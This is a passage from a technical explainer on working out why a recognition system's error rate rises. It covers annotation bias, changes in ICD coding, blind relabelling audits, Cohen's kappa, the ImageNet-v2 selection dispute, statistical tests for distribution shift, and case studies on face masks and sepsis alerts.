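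Researchers accept some of this risk because suggestions help people notice things. The annotators in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) saw the top 20 model predictions for each picture, which prevented many omissions. Volkov and colleagues also showed predictions and warn that they may influence annotators. They cite a test on difficult pictures where the model GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators. The annotators then adopted its answer in about half of the cases. The paper takes this to mean that the model had caught human mistakes, but some annotators may have deferred to it.

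An operator can measure this effect by hiding the suggestion for a random tenth of the cases. If the clerks' labels disagree with the system twice as often when they can't see its answer, the ordinary labels understate its errors by about half. The operator can also add a few deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many the clerks accept.

### When an official definition changes

On 1 October 2015, US health care switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code system for diagnoses. The US had already switched for causes of death in 1999, according to *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019), so death records and treatment records changed codes 16 years apart. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined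 insurance claims for more than 18 million people from 2010 to 2017 and found that some categories of diagnosis rose or fell by 20 percent or more at the 2015 switch. Illnesses do not change that much overnight, so most of the change must come from the coding.

Such a jump can coincide with an abrupt loss of accuracy. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a model trained on data up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its ability to rank patients by risk declined slowly at first, then rapidly from October to December 2015. The timing suggests that the new codes were responsible, but diagnosis codes can be both inputs to such a model (part of X\*) and the labels it predicts (Y\*). To find out which caused the loss, an investigator can have doctors confirm a sample of outcomes from the patients' notes. If the model does as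 well as before against the confirmed outcomes, the label codes were the problem. If it still does badly, the next step is to translate the input codes back into the old system.

Translating the codes may not remove the break completely. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* converted the old and new codes in a set of hospital records to a common form, but the periods still fell into distinct groups according to their mix of codes. The conversion may have been imperfect, or the patients may have changed.

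Whether a revised definition causes labelling drift or concept shift depends on what the system is for. Suppose a medical society lowers the limit for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, and a patient has a reading of 135. If the system predicts strokes, its task is the same because the patient's risk has not changed. If its operator had used the diagnosis of high blood pressure as a proxy for that risk, the new limit changes only the label, which is labelling drift. But if the system lists everyone who meets the official definition, the patient now belongs on the list. The true class has changed, which is concept shift, and a system that still uses 140 makes real errors.

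Both can happen together if the clerks are slow to adopt the new rule. Their outdated labels then agree with the outdated system, so the measured error stays low for weeks after the real error has risen. It jumps only when the clerks catch up, so the change point in the measured error comes too late. To find how much of the rise comes from the definition, investigators can label the same stored cases under each definition and score the system against both sets of labels. No statistical test can show which set is right, because that depends on what the system is for.

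### A blind audit

To compare stored pictures from before and after the change point, the investigator takes a random sample from each period, removes the dates, the original labels and the system's answers, and shuffles the samples together. The same auditors then relabel all the pictures. Their standards may drift during the week, but shuffling makes the drift affect old and new pictures equally. The investigator also repeats some pictures without telling the auditors, to check how consistent each auditor is.

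The investigator then compares the fresh labels with the original labels and with the system's answers. If the auditors make few mistakes, the results for the car-or-van system might follow one of these patterns.

| Original labels that differ from the fresh ones | System's answers that differ from the fresh ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% before, 8% after | 2% before, 2% after | The original labels got worse |
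| 1% before, 1% after | 2% before, 9% after | The system or the cases changed |
| 1% before, 8% after | 2% before, 9% after | The pictures became harder for everyone, or there were two faults |

The last pattern requires evidence other than the picture, such as the vehicle's registration papers, because the auditors may also have trouble making out the bad pictures.

The investigator can also sort the disagreements, first by the date each picture was taken and then by the date it was labelled. These dates differ when clerks work through a backlog, labelling some pictures from 5 March in March and others in April. If the disagreements begin with pictures taken after a certain day, regardless of when clerks labelled them, the system or the cases probably changed. If they begin with labels entered after a certain day, even for old pictures, the labelling probably changed. A rise for one clerk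 suggests fatigue or a misunderstanding, while a rise for all of them on the same day suggests new instructions or a new screen.

Averages over a whole project can hide such a change. If nine batches have 95 percent agreement and the tenth has 60, the average is still 91.5 percent. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) therefore recommends giving annotators the same small set of known items at the start of each batch. It also suggests having them label the same texts together in online sessions, because agreement was almost perfect when they had worked within a minute of each other. Joint sessions would be risky in an audit, because people who work together can influence one another, and their agreement is then weak evidence that their labels are right.

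### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will still agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance from how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clerks each label 50 of 100 vehicles as vans and the rest as cars, and agree on 80 of the 100. By chance they would both say "van" for 25 percent and both say "car" for another 25 percent, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

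Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one class is rare. Suppose each clerk labels only four vehicles as vans, and they agree on one van and 93 cars. Agreement is 94 percent, but pₑ is now 0.923 and kappa only 0.22. The same problem affects *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation between people and AI controllers. Three raters checked proposed labels. They confirmed the label in 98.1 percent of their 470 verdicts, answered "uncertain" in the other nine, and never called a label wrong. The paper warns that kappa can approach zero in such data despite more than 90 percent agreement. Including a few deliberately wrong labels would have been a more informative test, because it would have shown whether the raters ever reject one.

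This makes kappa a poor warning sign by itself. Suppose two clerks each mislabel 5 percent of vehicles, independently of each other. If half the vehicles are vans, their kappa is 0.81. If a prevalence shift reduces vans to 2 percent, kappa falls to 0.25, even though the clerks' error rates haven't changed. An investigator should therefore also report how often the clerks chose each label for each true class, P(Y\*|Y).

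### Settling the disagreements

Where the fresh and original labels differ, someone has to decide which is right, a step called adjudication. The simplest method is a majority vote, but it gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), another relabelling project, asked five raters about each proposed label and combined their answers with a method by Dawid and Skene. In its usual form, the method starts with provisional answers, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, gives the more reliable raters more weight, and repeats until the answers stop changing. Majority voting also did well in that project, but not as well as the Dawid and Skene method.

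Neither method corrects a mistake that all the raters share. One ImageNet picture was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks nearly identical to the North American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. At the car park, the registration record can settle such cases. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of the cases on which all the raters agreed.

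Even careful audits can disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the two ImageNet relabellings. One found 11.1 percent of the original labels wrong and the other 15.7 percent, and they agreed on whether a label was right for 86 percent of the pictures. These figures give a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only about 0.4.

Checking only the cases that the system appears to get wrong saves money and can reveal a change in the labels, but it can't give the overall rate of label errors. It also misses every case in which the label and the system make the same mistake. In the car-or-van example, wrong labels account for 33 percent of the apparent errors when 1 percent of labels are wrong, and for 81 percent when 8 percent are. Checking 100 apparent errors from each period would reveal that change. Guo found that wrong labels were also concentrated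 among the apparent errors in ImageNet. They occurred in 28 percent of the pictures that one standard classifier got wrong, and in 61 percent of those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

### How many cases to relabel

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in label errors from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the investigator needs roughly this many cases from each period:

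n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For detecting a rise from 1 to 8 percent, the formula gives about 134 cases per period. The formula is unreliable when a sample is expected to contain only one or two errors, so 200 is safer. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300 cases per period. Label errors can cluster as misreadings do, for example when one tired clerk makes most of them, so the sample should cover many clerks and days.

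### The ImageNet-v2 dispute

Annotation can lower a score even when the labels are correct, because annotators often help to choose the test cases. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the steps that had produced the original ImageNet test set to build a new one of 10,000 pictures, now known as ImageNet-v2. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Crowd workers saw 48 pictures at a time and marked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who mark a picture is its selection frequency, and the researchers chose new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

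Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. With 10,000 pictures, chance could account for about one point of the drop. Each point gained on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one, which is evidence against overfitting to the old test. If years of tuning had fitted the models to that test, the newest models should have gained less on the new one.

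The researchers suspected small differences in the annotation process, and compared three rules for choosing pictures from the same candidates.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take pictures with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

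They had reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, so the choice of pictures alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points. They concluded that the models perform poorly on slightly harder pictures. This was puzzling because the matching should have made the new pictures as easy as the old ones.

Engstrom and colleagues offered an explanation. The earlier team had asked only about ten workers per picture, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter and the new candidates had not, so a candidate that scored 0.75 was more likely to have scored that high by chance than an original with the same score. Similarly, if someone flips many fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, the kept coins will average only about five heads on the next ten flips.

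In a simplified model from the paper, the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The originals follow a similar curve shifted towards higher values. With n workers per picture, the share of the new set that behaves like the originals is

n / (n + α + β)

and the rest behaves like unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give a share of 71 percent and 40 workers give 91 percent.

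To test the explanation, the researchers mixed the old and new pictures together and showed each one to 40 workers. The earlier team had measured average selection frequencies of 71 percent for the old set and 73 percent for the new one. The new measurement gave 85.2 and 80.7 percent, so the new pictures were less clear to the workers. Reweighting the new set to match the old one reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained, because even 40 votes are noisy. Correcting for it with the jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model gave 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5. By that estimate, biased selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

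The earlier team's data support this explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts. They also note that their model leaves out some influences, including differences in how readily workers mark any picture and a possible change in standards between the two projects. The two papers disagree less than it may seem, because both find that accuracy depends strongly on selection frequency. The later one also explains why the new set contained so many pictures with low selection frequencies.

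*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020, including several members of the original team) counted any valid label for a picture as correct, and the models still lost 5 to 8 points on the new set. Five trained people lost less than one point each. Each person labelled only 1,000 pictures from each set, so a true loss of two points is possible, but the models clearly lost more. This result is compatible with the selection bias, since pictures that untrained workers find unclear may be easy for trained people and hard for models. It also suggests that the models have a real weakness with such pictures.

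In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute the drop to pictures with several valid labels, which they estimate make up 48 percent of the new set and 16 percent of the old. When they accepted any valid label, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, depending on the model, and 78 of 315 models lost less than one point. However, the labels for the two sets came from separate relabelling projects that used different procedures. The paper cites an earlier estimate of 34.4 percent for the new set and 30.0 percent for the old, and Volkov and colleagues found 33.3 percent in the old set. Much of the difference between 48 and 16 percent may therefore come from the procedures, a problem that a mixed, blind audit avoids.

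Wrong labels may also explain part of the drop. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which two strong models agreed and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label. It did so for 4.74 percent of these pictures in the old set, judged by the corrected labels, and 11.15 percent in the new set. From the difference, they infer that at least 436 of the 10,000 new pictures are mislabeled. This estimate assumes that the models are as reliable on the new set as on the old, which is the point in dispute. If the new pictures are harder, some of those 436 labels may be right and both models wrong.

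An operator who replaces an old reference set can make the same mistake. If clerks' votes decide which new pictures go in, other clerks should judge a mixture of old and new pictures before anyone compares the system's scores on the two sets.

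## Testing for a change in the cases the system meets

A recognition system can start making more errors because it is processing different cars, patients or faces, even though every part of it works as before. The investigator must determine which kind of distribution shift occurred and whether it can explain the errors. Covariate shift, prevalence shift and concept shift cause errors in different ways, and some tests that detect one miss another.

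### Fewer true cases, more false alarms

Suppose a system that screens mammograms flags 90 percent of women with cancer (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of women without it (its specificity). At first, doctors send only women at high risk, and 10 percent of them have cancer. Then the clinic opens to everyone, and the share falls to 1 percent. The table gives the results for 10,000 women.

| | 10% have cancer | 1% have cancer |
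|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| Women without cancer | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |
| Share of all women the system gets wrong | 5.5% | 5.05% |

In symbols, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of alarms that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The doctors used to find cancer after two in three alarms, and now they find it after fewer than one in six. The model is the same, a woman with cancer is as likely as before to get an alarm, and the overall error rate has even fallen slightly, but the doctors may well conclude that the system has broken.

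To test this explanation, the investigator measures sensitivity and specificity separately on labelled cases from both periods. If neither has changed and the formula gives the new share of correct alarms, the fall in prevalence is a sufficient explanation. If sensitivity has also fallen, the fall in prevalence is not the whole explanation. For example, women without symptoms may have smaller tumours that are harder to see, so the tumours the system meets have changed in appearance as well as frequency.

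Prevalence can change within days. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people with few or no symptoms may seek tests after a celebrity's diagnosis.

### When the scenes or their meaning change

Under covariate shift, the system makes more errors because it meets more of the scenes it handles badly, such as the dark pictures after the theatre opened next to the car park. Comparing error rates among similar scenes therefore shows no change, even though the overall rate rises.

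The new feature can be something nobody thought of as part of the case. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a test of a commercial program that looks for skin cancer. The program examined the same spots before and after someone marked them with a surgical pen, and its specificity differed by up to 40 percent depending on the marking. If a clinic starts marking spots before photographing them, the program could start raising false alarms the same day.

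Concept shift causes errors even on familiar cases. The same supplement cites a study of laboratory tests in which, for up to 86 percent of the tests, the time of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result did. Doctors who order a test at three in the morning are probably worried about the patient. If the hospital later makes the test part of a routine set, the same entry in the record indicates a lower risk than before, and the model's risk scores will be too high. The error rate therefore rises among similar records, which would not happen under covariate shift.

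These comparisons need labeled cases from both periods. Without labels, the investigator can only check whether the inputs or the model's outputs have changed, using a two-sample test.

### Comparing the model's outputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers, such as the scores that the model gave to a reference set and to this week's pictures. For every possible score t, the investigator calculates the share of scores at or below t in each set. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares:

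D = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

Suppose 20 percent of the old scores and 30 percent of the new ones are 0.95 or lower. D is then at least 0.10. With n old and m new scores that are independent of one another, chance alone makes D exceed

1.36 × √((n + m) / (nm))

about 5 percent of the time. For 2,000 old and 500 new scores this limit is 0.068, so a gap of 0.10 is good evidence of a change. If the model gives a score for each of several classes, the investigator tests each class separately and applies the Bonferroni correction.

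With very large samples, the test detects trivial differences. For two sets of 100,000 scores, the limit is only 0.006, and a little more rain could cause a gap that large, so the size of D matters as well as its significance. The choice of reference set also matters. Comparing December with June will reveal a shift every year, so an investigator who wants to know what was different this December should compare it with earlier Decembers.

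A change in the inputs can also leave the mix of scores unchanged. If a new group of patients gets the same mix of high and low scores as the old group, the test won't detect the change, even if the model is now wrong about different people.

### Comparing the images themselves

Pictures have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the investigator first runs them through an encoder, a neural network that summarizes each picture as a short list of numbers called features. The investigator then uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on these features to check whether old and new pictures are less similar to each other than pictures within each group are.

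The calculation needs a measure of similarity between two pictures, called a kernel. A common choice is

κ(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ)

where z and z′ are the two lists of features and ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between them. The kernel is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The scale σ is set from the data, typically as the median distance between pictures. For m old pictures z and n new pictures z′, the estimate is

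MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ κ(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σ κ(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a picture with itself. MMD² is the average similarity among the old pictures, plus the average similarity among the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. If both groups came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero.

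To judge whether 0.12 is large, the investigator pools all the pictures, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD² again. If only 12 of 1,000 such splits give a value of 0.12 or more, chance is a poor explanation. Pictures that belong together, such as the four images that usually make up a mammography examination, have to stay in the same group, because separating them would produce too many false alarms.

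### Training a classifier to tell old from new

In a third test, the investigator labels the earlier pictures "old" and the recent ones "new", trains a second model to tell them apart using half of each group, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, its expected accuracy is 50 percent. Suppose it labels 56 percent of 1,000 test pictures correctly, half of them old and half new. Chance would give 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the difference between the groups is real.

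The pictures the classifier most confidently labels as new often show what the difference is. If nearly all of them contain snow, the investigator can examine the effect of snow next. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that classifiers of this kind tend to help describe a shift and judge whether it is harmful. For detection alone, their best results came from two-sample tests that used an already trained classifier to reduce each input to a few numbers.

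A classifier can also succeed for a reason unrelated to the errors, such as a date printed in the corner of each picture. Covering the date and training again shows whether any other difference remains. If the same car appears in both the training and the test pictures, the classifier may have memorized it, so all pictures of one car belong in the same half. Continuous monitoring with this method also takes a lot of computation because every new batch needs its own classifier.

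### From detecting a shift to identifying it

A significant result in any of these tests shows that something changed but not what kind of shift it was. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure that tries to find out without labels for the new images:

1. Run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's outputs for each class and an MMD test on the image features, with a Bonferroni correction for the total number of tests. Continue only if there is a significant difference.
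2. Estimate the prevalence of each class among the new images.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has the estimated prevalence.
4. Compare the new images with the resampled reference set.

If the new images contain more disease but otherwise look the same, resampling should remove the difference. The table shows how the researchers interpret the results.

| Image features after resampling | Model outputs | Conclusion |
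|---|---|---|
| No longer differ | Not needed | Prevalence shift |
| Still differ | Differed before resampling but not after it | Both prevalence shift and covariate shift |
| Still differ | Any other result | Covariate shift only |

The estimate of prevalence in the second step may seem impossible without labels, but the mammography example shows the principle. If a system with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent flags a share f of the women, the prevalence must be

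p = (f − 0.05) / 0.85

In the second column of that example the system flagged 5.85 percent of the women, which gives a prevalence of 1 percent. Roschewitz and colleagues use a finer method that works with the full scores. It looks for weights w that make the following equation as nearly true as possible for every class i:

P_old(i) = average over the new images of [p(i|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x)]

Here p(i|x) is the model's probability for class i given image x, and wᵢ is the new frequency of class i divided by its old frequency. The division reduces the influence of images from classes that have become more common, so the average should return to the old frequencies. (The paper first defines the ratio the other way up, but its later equations only work with the version given here.)

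### How well the identification works

The researchers tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created each shift by drawing test images in chosen proportions, for example with more women or more images from one scanner, and repeated every test 200 times.

Tests on outputs and tests on features detected different shifts. The output test was best at detecting prevalence shifts, of which the feature tests found fewer than half on average. The feature tests were better at detecting changes in the mix of scanners. With 250 mammography examinations, they detected at least 80 percent of these changes, except when the encoder had random weights, while the output test detected only 25 percent. When the share of women among the chest X-ray patients changed, the output test detected this less than 5 percent of the time, no more often than expected from false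 alarms.

The choice of encoder also affects which changes the test detects. A network trained to find pneumonia may keep little information about anything else, so its features can miss a change in the patients. Encoders trained without labels did better. They detected 85 percent of the shifts in the share of women when given 250 images and all of them when given 1,000. One trained only on everyday photographs from ImageNet worked well on medical images, so an operator may not need to train one specially for them.

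This may help explain why studies disagree about the best test. Roschewitz and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on retinal images in which MMD did worse than either tests on outputs or a classifier trained to tell old data from new. Such rankings depend on which shifts and encoders a study includes. An investigator doesn't know in advance which shift has occurred, so running both kinds of test is safer than choosing one.

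The next table shows how often the full procedure named the right kind of shift.

| Shift | New images | Average share identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and covariate together | 1,000 | 85% |

The average for combined shifts covers results that varied widely between datasets. In the retinal photographs, the procedure identified all the shifts that combined a new image source with a new prevalence, but it identified only 77 percent of them in one set of chest X-rays and 79 percent in the mammograms.

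The estimate of prevalence is a weak point because it assumes that each class looks the same as before. Suppose prevalence stays at 1 percent but a new scanner raises the false alarm rate from 5 to 12.7 percent. The system now flags 13.5 percent of the women, and the formula gives a prevalence of 10 percent. Resampling the reference set to 10 percent could make the outputs match while the features still differ, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that both the scanner and the prevalence had changed. An upgrade like the one to the Scottish mammography machines, which raised the program's scores, could cause this mistake. A small labelled sample would reveal it, because 200 women should include about 20 with cancer if the prevalence is 10 percent, but only about two if it is still 1 percent.

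### New patients or a new scanner

The procedure does not distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the patients, since it counts both as covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded details, such as patients' ages, but warn that these can reveal only changes in what the hospital records.

Device records are the most useful addition because they let the investigator repeat the feature test separately for each scanner. If the pictures changed on only one of five scanners, and the hospital assigns patients to scanners more or less at random, the scanner is the likely cause. If they changed on all five in the same week, the patients may have changed, or the supplier may have updated every scanner at once. The investigator can distinguish these two explanations by checking the update records and scans of a fixed test object.

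When each clinic has its own scanner and its own patients, either could cause a difference between clinics. The investigator can compare patients of the same age and diagnosis across clinics, or look for people examined at more than one. Even a few dozen such people can help, because their anatomy changes little between visits a month apart.

### Why concept shift needs labels

Tests on inputs or outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as the switch from the letter O to an identical zero on new number plates. The pictures and scores stay the same, so comparing more pictures will not reveal the change unless the investigator also knows their true classes.

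With labels, the investigator can compare similar cases from the two periods. If the error rate on plates with the round character in the third place rose from 1 percent before the change point to 50 percent after it, and the pictures look the same, the shape has probably changed meaning. The investigator has to do a blind audit of the labels first, because clerks who have started typing a zero for every O would produce the same pattern.

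### Betting against an unchanged world

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tests for concept shift and covariate shift at the same time, case by case as the labels arrive. It uses conformal test martingales, which the report on D3M criticized for reacting to harmless changes. The method is meant to correct that weakness.

The method first measures how strange each new case is. For a model that predicts a number, strangeness can be the size of the prediction error. Suppose a new error is larger than all but 4 of 99 earlier ones. Counting the new error itself, 5 of the 100 errors are at least that large, so the new case's conformal p-value is about 0.05. As long as nothing changes, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

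The program then bets against that even spread. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and after each case multiplies it by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With a bet on small values, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1 whatever the bet, so the money has no tendency to grow. Such a process is called a martingale. The chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. After a harmful change, large errors keep coming and the money grows quickly. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would take it past 100.

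WATCH runs two of these martingales. One uses only the inputs and measures how strange each one is by its distance from the most similar earlier cases. The other uses the model's errors, so it needs true labels. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH begins to reweight the earlier cases so that their mix matches the new one. In the car park, dark pictures went from 5 to 50 percent of the total, so each old dark picture would count ten times as much as before and each old daylight picture about half as much. An error on a dark picture would then no longer seem unusual.

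| Inputs alone | Errors, after any reweighting | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No shift detected |
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that reweighting can account for |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The paper illustrates these with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition caused by infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital gets more young adults, who are well represented in the training data, reweighting is enough. If it gets patients much older than any in the training data, there are no similar cases to reweight, and both martingales raise an alarm. If a new strain of bacteria makes children much sicker than before, the patients' ages stay the same while the model's errors grow, and only the second martingale reacts.

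In the second row of the table, the car park's error rate rose from 1 to 5.5 percent after the theatre opened, and accurate reweighting could account for all of the extra errors. The absence of an alarm would then mean only that the errors were expected with so many dark pictures, and drivers could still be getting poor service. WATCH responds to such a shift by adjusting the range of answers it presents as plausible, which helps only if the system uses that range.

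### How strong the evidence for WATCH is

In tests on data from a US survey of medical spending, an ordinary conformal martingale raised alarms after a harmless covariate shift, but WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared how many cases WATCH and an earlier method needed to detect a concept shift. The earlier method tracks how often the true value falls outside the predicted range. Both methods had a 1 percent limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

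| Data | WATCH | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

WATCH's speed advantage was much smaller under a weaker guarantee that allows occasional false alarms. It disappeared on the bicycle data, where WATCH took 156 cases and the fastest version of the earlier method took 154. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so WATCH contributes reweighting and diagnosis rather than speed.

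The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. The researchers show that the two martingales follow the expected patterns on simulated data and on the medical spending data, but the curves are averages over 20 and 200 runs. An investigator has only one run, and the averages don't show how often a single run leads to the right diagnosis. The rule also misses a concept shift that happens together with a covariate shift, because both martingales raise an alarm and the table gives "extreme covariate shift". A covariate shift too small for the input martingale to detect could be mistaken for a concept shift.

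The guarantee against false alarms depends on the estimated weights being right, so an alarm may also mean that the program estimated them badly. Earlier versions of the paper left out a condition that one of the main theorems needs. The current version adds it, and the researchers say that this does not affect the experiments.

### Face recognition when masks spread

In 2020, people in many countries began to wear face masks within a few weeks, and face recognition systems received pictures unlike those their developers had planned for. To measure the effect, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of a million people (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*). Each algorithm had to decide whether a photograph taken at the US border showed the same person as an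 earlier application photograph. The researchers ran the test with the original border photographs, then again with masks digitally added to them.

With the threshold set to accept no more than 1 impostor in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to recognize about 0.3 percent of people without masks and about 5 percent of people with the largest masks, which hid about 70 percent of the face. Other algorithms that failed on fewer than 1 percent of unmasked faces failed on 20 to 50 percent of masked ones. The usual remedy for a failed match is a second attempt, which may not help when the mask is the cause.

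This was a covariate shift, since a mask changes a person's appearance but not their identity. The test isolates the cause well because it uses the same photographs with and without masks, so neither the people nor the camera can explain the difference. An investigator who suspects a visible change can copy the method by adding snow, glare or a new plate frame to old pictures with trusted labels. But an artificial change may leave out part of the real one. For instance, a real black mask can cause a camera to overexpose the area around the eyes, which a drawn mask can't do.

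Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported on 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. The table compares the two groups. Its last three rows show how many times more often the median algorithm failed with a mask than without one.

| | Before the pandemic | Since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the best algorithms with masks | About 5% | 2.4 to 5% |
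| Failures of some otherwise good algorithms with masks | 20 to 50% | 10 to 40% |
| Mask below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Mask over part of the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Mask up to near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

The median failure rate with masks was about 25 percent lower in the newer group, and some developers had cut theirs by a factor of ten. NIST did not know which developers had designed their algorithms for masks, but improvements of that size suggest that several had. Even so, the best results with masks only matched the best results without masks from mid-2017.

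The second report also found that when both photographs showed masks, most algorithms accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. Masks in only one of the two photographs had usually made false matches slightly rarer. An airport that took a new reference photograph of each masked passenger at check-in might have wrongly rejected fewer people but let through far more impostors. Two developers, Idemia and Pensees, had algorithms that kept the false match rate about constant for every combination of masked and unmasked photographs.

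### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

Many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis. In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at that hospital and 23 others. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and lined up the records by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The figures below are daily averages for the week beginning on each day shown.

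| Days since the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled in three weeks, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of the healthier patients were no longer there. In the week that began on day 7, the share rose even though the number of alerts fell slightly.

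The absence of these patients can explain only part of the rise in the alert rate. Suppose that none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert. The remaining 6,634 patients would still have produced 953 alerts a day, a rate of 14 percent. The actual rate was 21 percent, so at least 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than the earlier ones or who resembled sepsis patients on the model's inputs.

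Finlayson and colleagues regard the Michigan case as a dataset shift that changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In the terms used here, that is a concept shift. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of fever and fast breathing used to have bacterial sepsis. If COVID-19 brings in another 100 patients with the same pattern and no bacterial infection, the chance that a patient with this pattern has bacterial sepsis falls from 30 to 15 percent, but the model still gives all of them the old score.

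Wong and colleagues are more cautious, although one of them, Karandeep Singh, also signed the letter by Finlayson and colleagues. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so they can't tell from their counts how many of the extra alerts were false. Some may have been right, because COVID-19 patients were often very ill. To find out, doctors could review a random sample of patients with the same score from before and after the first COVID-19 case. If sepsis was equally common in both groups, the hospitals had more high-risk patients. If it was rarer in the later group, the meaning of the score had changed. Switching off the alerts could have been sensible in either case, because even correct alerts can overwhelm a hospital with too few staff to answer them.

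### People who adapt on purpose

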